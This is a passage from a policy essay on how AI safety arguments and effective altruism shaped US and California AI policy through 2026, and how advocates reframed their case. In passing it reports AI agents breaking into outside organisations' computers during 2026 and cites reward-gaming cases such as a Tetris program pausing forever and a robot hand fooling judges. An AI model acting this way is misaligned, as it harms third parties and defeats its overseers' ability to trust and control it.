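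That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees technology, raised this in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is one of the fullest official attacks on the influence of AI safety advocates. Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially of the section on safety testing, and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. He added that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for work on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million of this, awarded in the month Biden signed the order, to be spent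 at Matheny's discretion.

This is a legitimate concern about influence, and Cruz also raised it in letters to federal agencies. He told them that donor-funded AI fellows might be serving their funders and "not the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The article cautions that an official's past ties to a think tank don't prove that its donors dictated his opinions.

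Cruz mentioned effective altruism only once in the RAND letter, however, when he described Tasha McCauley, who had left OpenAI's board. His main charge was that the administration wanted to censor conservatives. Harris had said at Bletchley that misinformation was one of the greatest threats to democracy, and Cruz took this as a sign that "safety" really meant censorship. He devoted a page to RAND's research on false information. He also said the order would protect established AI companies from competition. Some of his facts were wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, and he described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic nine months after Matheny had stepped down.

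Donald Trump would very likely have repealed the order even if RAND had had no ties to effective altruism. He promised to cancel it at a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, two weeks before Politico's article on RAND, and gave censorship as his reason. The 2024 Republican platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump repealed it hours after returning to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

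### Doubts about the science and the staff

The Biden administration set up its institute for testing AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful measurement. On 14 December 2023, six leading members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential, that outside experts rarely got to criticise and improve them, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold this research to the same standards as other science it funded.

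The letter is the clearest official objection to the quality of the argument in the whole period, and it did not come from people who wanted AI left alone. *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), from Data & Society, a research institute concerned with technology's effects on people's rights, drew on the letter to ask NIST for sounder safety methods. The letter may have made NIST more careful about its grants, but it did not stop NIST's AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million the following March.

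That month, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over plans to hire Paul Christiano. Christiano had helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, the group that returned its FTX grant. He had also said publicly that he saw a substantial chance of AI catastrophe. The article said staff feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. It relied on anonymous sources, and it isn't clear how many employees felt this way or whether anyone resigned. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) records that the commerce secretary made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety anyway, on 16 April.

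Two years later, under Trump, a similar objection seems to have succeeded. By then the administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had been an energy official in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had changed direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. This explanation is more plausible, because the Defense Department was in a bitter dispute with the company at the time.

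Burns lost his job, but the centre carried on with the work he would have directed. Within two weeks it announced agreements to test unreleased models from three more companies. Objections to a person's connections can determine who does a job without changing whether the government thinks it is worth doing.

### Two bills in California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener defended the bill on precautionary grounds, saying that with technology we have a history of waiting for harms to happen "and then wringing our hands".

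Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which deals with the same dangers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident |
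| Causes of harm | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure, crimes by poorly supervised AI, or something as grave | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes by unsupervised AI, or AI evading its developer's control |
| Main duties | Safety plan, reasonable care, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit | Published safety plan, reports on new models, notice of serious incidents |
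| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Neither law depends on the value of future generations or mentions human extinction. An accident that killed 51 people would meet SB 53's threshold, though the death of everyone alive would be about 160 million times larger. SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage are also roughly consistent with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million, so 50 deaths come to $685 million, not far from the $1 billion damage threshold.

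When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he had some sympathy with critics who called the danger speculative. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that people had to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and that he couldn't "solve for everything". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to reject the bill, partly because they thought it focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation and discrimination. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had also signed the House committee's letter to NIST.

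Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) used similar language. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed out that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". But he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He didn't mention effective altruism, longtermism or the bill's sponsors.

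Newsom's main objection was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one might be doing something harmless. The point is reasonable, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness. It uses the same threshold for the number of calculations and adds a test of the developer's revenue, so a dangerous model from a small company is exempt from most of its requirements. The objection that took up most of the veto message therefore can't have been decisive, unless Newsom changed his mind about it in the meantime. Senator Wiener immediately complained, in a statement published by his office, that the governor had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

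The cost to companies changed much more. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to develop, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $300 million for another. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. It also dropped the duty of reasonable care, the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Supporters of SB 1047 also thought critics exaggerated its burdens. *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, summarises most of the bill's requirements as having a safety policy, telling the state what it is and following it.

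Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the first bill, as did many investors. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said this bill would have stifled innovation. Anthropic asked for amendments, then decided the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. Meta and OpenAI gave it qualified praise after Newsom signed it, though the chamber of commerce still objected.

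Newsom did get more evidence in the meantime. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto he asked a group of experts to help the state design better rules. In June 2025 they concluded that evidence had grown both for AI's ability to help novices make weapons and for the danger of losing control of it. They recommended transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 follows much of their advice. They also wrote that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, which they thought uncertain, doing nothing would be extremely harmful. This is expected-value reasoning without the numbers, and Newsom still signed the bill.

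Comparing the two bills is the closest thing to an experiment on the style of argument, and it doesn't support the idea that suspicion defeated the first one. Both bills had the same author, addressed the same dangers and went to the same governor. Encode, an advocacy group that conservative critics later placed in the effective altruist network, sponsored both. SB 53, which Newsom signed, is if anything more explicit about the danger that sceptics find hardest to believe, since it names AI that evades its developer's control. Wiener presented SB 53 more modestly, as a matter of openness, and that may have helped. But he had also removed nearly all the expensive provisions, so the comparison can't show how much the presentation mattered.

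### The turn of 2026

The Trump administration began its second term by opposing AI safety rules but later adopted several of them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company first offered it to only about 50 organisations. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to 120, the White House objected on security grounds.

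On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) describes these as national security reviews. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) observes that officials justified these steps by citing immediate threats to national security, and said less about existential danger than officials had under Biden. Rumman Chowdhury, a former science envoy under Biden, called it a complete reversal and worried that the administration wanted to use the tests as a political tool.

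Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was the official whose concerns carried weight. He feared what Mythos could do to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Neither official needed a view about future generations to worry about the financial system.

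Business interests then slowed regulation. In May, David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The June order was milder than Hassett's comparison with drugs had suggested. It set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. In practice the government went further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

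Hegseth's punishment of Anthropic that February comes closest to naming effective altruism as a reason, but the dispute was over limits on military use. When an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September, the majority accepted a different argument, that the company's power to influence its own models endangered the military. Distrust of the company's beliefs may have made the punishment harsher, but it had no obvious effect on whether the government thought AI was dangerous, since the Commerce Department was soon treating Anthropic's models as too dangerous to sell.

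### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

In posts dismissing AI fears on 14 September 2026, Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put these fears in the same category as climate change and his impeachments. He argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

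On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration had decided that day to use for AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

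That promise refers to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed over the summer, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Trump may not have changed his mind about extinction, since he could consistently believe that robots will never conquer the world and still want AI companies to stop hacking people. But the accord shows that a president can reject the most extreme version of the argument, insult the people who make it and still adopt a weak form of what many of them recommend.

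Polls gave Trump another reason. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a survey from the week after his posts, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought slowing down would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away. Hashim, Irwin and Ford had warned in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026) that his position would hurt him later, and ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported that many Republican candidates disagreed with him.

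The companies gave up little in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI executives were among the largest donors to a political committee that supports Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. Sacks treated the accord as the end of the matter, while Amodei called it only a start.

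So far Amodei has been closer to the truth. By November a presidential task force was examining attacks by autonomous AI systems and considering how critical industries should report them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. These commitments are still voluntary, but they include outside audits, one of the requirements that SB 53 had left out in order to pass.

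### What moved policy?

The change of government in January 2025 best explains the repeal of Biden's order and the American position in Paris. It can't explain why the same administration started testing models in 2026, or why California's governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024 and kept the institute that Sunak had founded.

Competition with China explains government policy less well than officials' speeches suggest. Trump used it as an argument against slowing down, then signed the accord fifteen days later, though the rivalry had not changed. The same competition can be a reason for caution, because a government that fears Chinese hackers should want to find out what a model like Mythos can do before anyone else gets hold of it. Officials can cite China in support of almost any policy, so it is hard to tell when the rivalry changes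 what they do.

Business interests explain much about the form policy took. Expensive duties disappeared from the California bill, an order stalled after executives lobbied the president, and the accord left companies to supervise themselves. Business interests explain less well why governments acted at all, since Anthropic presumably did not want Commerce to take its best models off the market for nearly three weeks.

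Security scares and incidents fit the timing of government action best. Testing agreements followed Mythos within weeks, and the accord addressed the kind of break-in that companies had disclosed that summer. Polls and an approaching election probably affected the date of the accord, but most Americans had wanted safety rules for years without getting them from Washington. Earlier arguments about AI risk also contributed. CAISI could test models in 2026 because the Biden administration had created its predecessor in 2023, when the case for doing so rested much more on expert warnings than on anything an AI system had done.

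Officials in both parties also criticised the style of argument, complaining that the danger was hypothetical or the research unscientific. These complaints, which resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to untested probabilities, probably pushed governments towards asking for evidence and talking about national security. None of the official documents contains an objection to multiplying small chances by large numbers of future people. That objection appears only in the 2026 memo about shrimp and foreigners, whose author did not work for the White House. Distrust of people most clearly affected appointments, and is probably why Burns lost his post. Every measure that failed in these cases faced a serious obstacle other than suspicion of the argument.

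Part of the effect could still be missing from public documents. A legislator who doesn't introduce a bill because it sounds too much like science fiction doesn't have to explain that decision in writing, and a civil servant who leaves the word "extinction" out of a briefing seldom records why. If suspicion did stop proposals in this way, it probably stopped most of them before 2025, because supporters then had few incidents to cite and had to rely on the argument itself.

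## How have AI safety advocates changed the way they argue?

In early 2022, some AI safety advocates stopped appealing to the far future because they thought people could accept the case for AI safety without accepting longtermism. This was nine months before FTX went bankrupt, so the change did not begin as an attempt to avoid association with the scandal.

### Leaving out the year 30,000

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, argued in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022) that effective altruists could justify most of their work on existential risk with either of two claims. The first is that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and the second is that a biological catastrophe has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. Nanda himself put the risk from AI at 10 to 20%. He asked newcomers to accept only the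 1% figure, and no claims about future generations, because each extra step in an unfamiliar argument might lose them.

Nanda's case for the 1% starts from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible and is unlikely to be the best anyone can build. Gorillas survive mainly because people want them to, and humanity could end up equally dependent on a more intelligent machine. Such a machine might compete with people for power if it could make plans and understood what power would let it do. Nanda called these beliefs weird and said newcomers were right to be sceptical.

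He still relied partly on expected-value reasoning, since he asked people to spend their careers preventing something that may never happen. But he thought this required a much weaker commitment than maximising expected value, because nearly everyone wants bridges and planes to be far safer than 99.9%. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a 0.1% chance of crashing per flight would mean about 100 crashes daily. The comparison is a good reason to hold AI companies to a strict standard if the risk from AI is 1%, though it can't show that the risk is 1%.

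Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (Alexander, 2022). He complained that effective altruists introduced AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, early enough to kill "you and everyone you know". He thought that stressing the threat to people alive today was more persuasive, and that it directed objections to the most important question, whether the danger is real.

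Alexander also doubted that counting future people often changes what anyone should do. To find a case where it did, he had to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two come out equal for people now alive:

1 billion × 0.1 = 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million

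Concern for future generations would then be the deciding reason to prevent the war. But nobody can guarantee an end to poverty for a billion people, so he expected such choices to be rare.

William MacAskill disagreed in a long comment on Alexander's post, written around the time *What We Owe the Future* came out. He was nervous about promoting anything other than "what we fundamentally believe or care about", because allies who join for a different reason may leave when circumstances change. People who give up meat for their health, for example, may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens. Similarly, people who cared only about the present might learn how much AI could do for them, decide the risk was worth taking and try to speed up its development. Nick Bostrom's 2026 calculation shows that MacAskill's worry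 was reasonable. Bostrom counted only people now alive and came out in favor of building superintelligence despite a large risk.

### One sentence in 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, contains no calculation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, told The New York Times that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. People could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, and they did not have to agree about future generations.

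The drawback of this breadth was that the sentence gave no reasons. Readers had to rely on the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but also the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An argument from authority is easier to follow than an expected-value calculation such as 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, but it suffers more when readers distrust the people making it.

A month later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave reasons for concern in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, dividing the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents at careless organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. Only the last requires an AI system to act against its makers' wishes, so a reader who finds that far-fetched can still consider the other three.

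Comparing AI with weapons has since become common. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne observe that people regularly describe AI as a threat on a par with nuclear and biological weapons. The comparison is useful to advocates because governments already spend money on those dangers without counting the benefits to future generations. But nuclear weapons exist and have killed people, so a sceptic can agree that governments should prevent nuclear war and still deny that AI is a comparable threat.

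### What should a government pay?

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. The paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Thorstad is the same philosopher who found mistakes in the astronomical sums.

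Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent, they get the chance of at least one:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. With a world population of just under 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens. That makes the chance of dying this way within ten years about 1%, which they estimate is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

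They then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points. The benefit is therefore:

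0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 expected American lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used for preventing one death. The last step treats the whole benefit as arriving at the end of the decade and discounts it by 7% a year, the highest rate that government guidance required. The table compares these cautious inputs with the ones Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

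| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit, cautiously estimated, is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

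The calculation leaves out foreigners' lives, smaller disasters and the possibility that people would pay more to avoid an especially horrible death, any of which would strengthen the case. It also leaves out the cost of restricting AI companies, because the package funds research and governance work without slowing them down. It therefore can't settle the 2026 argument over whether the industry should slow down.

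The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and saying the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find this plausible but have no evidence that measures it. At the cautious values, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the total risk they assume. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the package would have to remove a third of the total risk to break even.

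AI also accounts for surprisingly little of the money. Of the $319.6 billion in spending they list, nearly $300 billion goes to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI, even though AI accounts for more than half of the risk. For pandemics, they have a second argument that doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They have no similar argument for AI. Spending $10 billion on AI would be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000, but nobody could check whether it had reduced the risk by that much.

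The result also depends on the country's size. A country with a fifth of America's population and the same value per life would gain about $129 billion from the same fall in risk, so it should not pay $400 billion by itself. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost, though that requires an agreement.

### Why not pay for longtermism in full?

Shulman and Thornley think a democracy can't act on the longtermist argument because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. If a government valued each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at $7 million and didn't discount them, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $7 × 10¹⁹, or roughly 600,000 times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley's examples of what this could justify include raising taxes on consumption, cutting pensions and medical care, and building remote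 colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject a government that adopted such policies, and they think it would be wrong to impose them on the public.

They also think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures pass it and later ones add less. If there were a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's future, the overall risk would be 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first probability would cut the overall risk to 0.5%. An early-warning system that then halves the second would cut it to 0.25%, half as large a reduction.

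Longtermists may still try to persuade people to care more about the future. If each American became willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. But Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not privately ask officials for more than citizens want to pay. A commitment to stay within that limit is meant to reassure people who may fear that longtermists with power would go too far.

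### Near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went in the opposite direction with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what they have made, so a superintelligent system would have goals that nobody chose. Such a system, they say, would have little use for humans and could easily defeat them. They therefore expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for governments to stop everyone from trying.

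This avoids Pascal's mugging completely, but it makes the argument harder to win, because a conclusion can't be nearly certain if it depends on many doubtful steps. If disaster requires five independent things to be true and each is 90% likely, the chance of all five is 59%. For that chance to reach 95%, each would have to be about 99% likely. For it to reach 5%, each would have to be only about 55% likely. Yudkowsky usually answers that an outcome can be easier to predict than the events leading to it. For example, a beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of the moves. This is a good reply if superintelligence would be an opponent, but that is one of the steps in dispute.

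The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, also argues from familiar corporate failures. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* responds to the hope that careless AI companies will fail before they become dangerous. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies remained giants. These examples show that careless firms can survive, though neither firm's mistakes threatened everyone.

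The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, while New Scientist's found it readable but its argument fatally flawed. Some people who take AI risk seriously were also disappointed. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who works on AI policy, reports in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that MacAskill found the book and its arguments disappointing. She describes people who put the chance of extinction above 50% as a loud minority within AI safety, and says most of the people she knows in the field work on narrower problems such as cybersecurity, computer chips and finding out when models fail.

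### Arguing from things that have happened

Researchers had recorded AI systems misbehaving long before 2026, and Shulman and Thornley cite several small, harmless cases. A program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a simulated robot hand fooled human judges by appearing on camera to grasp an object. Another system learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, but kept going right when researchers moved the coin. These examples support the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended.

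The break-ins of summer 2026 gave advocates evidence from real companies' computers, and arguing from it doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls OpenAI's conduct negligent and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He thinks the company took the risk because it wanted a good score on a hacking test that it regarded as a step towards superintelligence.

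Newport argues only that companies should take reasonable care, as the law already requires of drivers. That makes his argument easy to accept, but it doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction. A company could secure its tests and fairly say that it had dealt with his complaint. Someone who sees the same incident as a warning of a much larger disaster still has to explain why more capable systems would be harder to contain, and for that they need Ord's argument about goals and shutdown.

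Other advocates now spend more time arguing that the danger is preventable. The AI safety researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that AI companies keep racing partly because they think nobody can stop the race, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He disagrees because advanced AI needs enormous numbers of computer chips and a great deal of energy, and governments could control access to both. Arguing that the race can be stopped addresses a doubt that estimates of the stakes cannot remove, because even a threat to 10¹⁶ lives is a poor reason to act if nothing would help.

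### Leaving the name behind

Many people who came to AI safety through effective altruism have also stopped using its name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want political alliances far larger than a niche philosophy could attract. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* attributes the change to scandals such as FTX and says the ideas have outlived the label. Both explanations are probably true of some people. Olvera adds a third, that AI safety now recruits many people who were never effective altruists.

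Nanda, who had wanted to leave moral philosophy out of the introduction, wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that he was still an effective altruist and not merely "EA adjacent". He took FTX as a reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, and saw no conflict between that and looking for the most effective ways to do good.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this is weaker evidence of distancing from effective altruism than it may seem. The foundation said it now wanted to work with many donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism either.

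Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism more directly. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's models, said that it was "not a theme of the organization". Torres nevertheless calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and counts Dario Amodei among the first effective altruists. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a person can truthfully decline a label while sharing many of the beliefs and friendships that go with it. Outsiders who want to know how Anthropic will behave care more about those beliefs and friendships than about the label.

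The Centre for Effective Altruism could hardly drop the name, and its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that he saw the attacks of 2026 as a chance to be more open. eNCA reports that Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no official spokesperson, although it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". MacAskill suggests a larger change in his memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He argues that the movement should take on neglected questions about a world with advanced AI, such as who will hold power and whether AI systems can be harmed, rather than fade away or retreat to global health and animal welfare.

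### Attacks from within AI safety

The last of those questions helped turn some AI safety advocates against effective altruism. Hendrycks, who had organised the 2023 statement, published *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, five days before the president called AI fears a hoax. The article described utilitarianism at AI companies as an "insider threat" and effective altruism as a movement aligned with it.

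Hendrycks's argument concerns total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If AI systems can feel, and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, the largest total might come from giving them everything. He cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom say total wellbeing would be much greater in the long run if digital minds of this kind filled the world. They explore a compromise that gives these minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

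The trade-off could arise with Bostrom's own numbers. Suppose one policy guarantees 10¹⁶ human lives, while another has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of leading to 10⁵² digital lives. The second has an expected value of 5 × 10⁵¹ lives, so someone who maximises the expected total should choose it. Advocates once used the same large numbers to argue for caution.

Hendrycks has better evidence about utilitarianism than about the employees he thinks it influences. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but worries that they would accept a risk of it. To show that such views are common, he cites a guess by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks also wants the government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once machines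 can do more of the research, which would mean judging employees by their moral philosophy.

Effective altruists took the essay seriously. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* called it well informed and said that the movement needed an answer. One commenter replied that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, just as slave owners would have disliked being told to count everyone equally. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which gives more weight to those one is more closely connected to. Another commenter asked whether Eigenism would also justify favouring one's own sex or race.

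*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) also argues that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI, and calls on "humanists" to take the lead. Some campaigners have already left. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* says its writer has given up on effective altruists who hoped to make AI companies safer by working with them. One reader objected that he had given $30,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, partly because of the writer's earlier posts. These critics say effective altruists are too close to the AI industry, which White House allies had accused them of trying to cripple.

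### Is it honest to lead with a different argument?

Critics suspect that the newer arguments hide the old one. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and says Americans deserve to know about it. Sankar is a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to governments, so he has an interest in the outcome of the debate. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of using global poverty to attract people and then leading them to AI doom.

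A serious objection to advocates leaving out their main reason for a policy is that this reason helps predict what they will ask for next. Someone who cares about the living will stop once the burdens of more safety outweigh its benefits to living people, while someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives may never stop. A legislator who agrees to the first request might reasonably want to know which kind of advocate she is dealing with. Nanda accepted part of this criticism, calling it a fair point when a commenter on the forum copy of his post said that his pitch left out beliefs essential to the commenter's own reasons for working on existential risk.

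The other answer is that people often support a policy for several reasons and may honestly offer the one their listener can share. A Quaker who opposes all wars can tell a neighbour that a particular war will cost too much, if she believes it. Nanda gives more weight to people alive now and doesn't consider himself a longtermist, so he isn't concealing his real motive. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise says existential risk is worth reducing "even without big philosophy ideas". But Alexander thought philosophers who really are motivated by the far future should say so.

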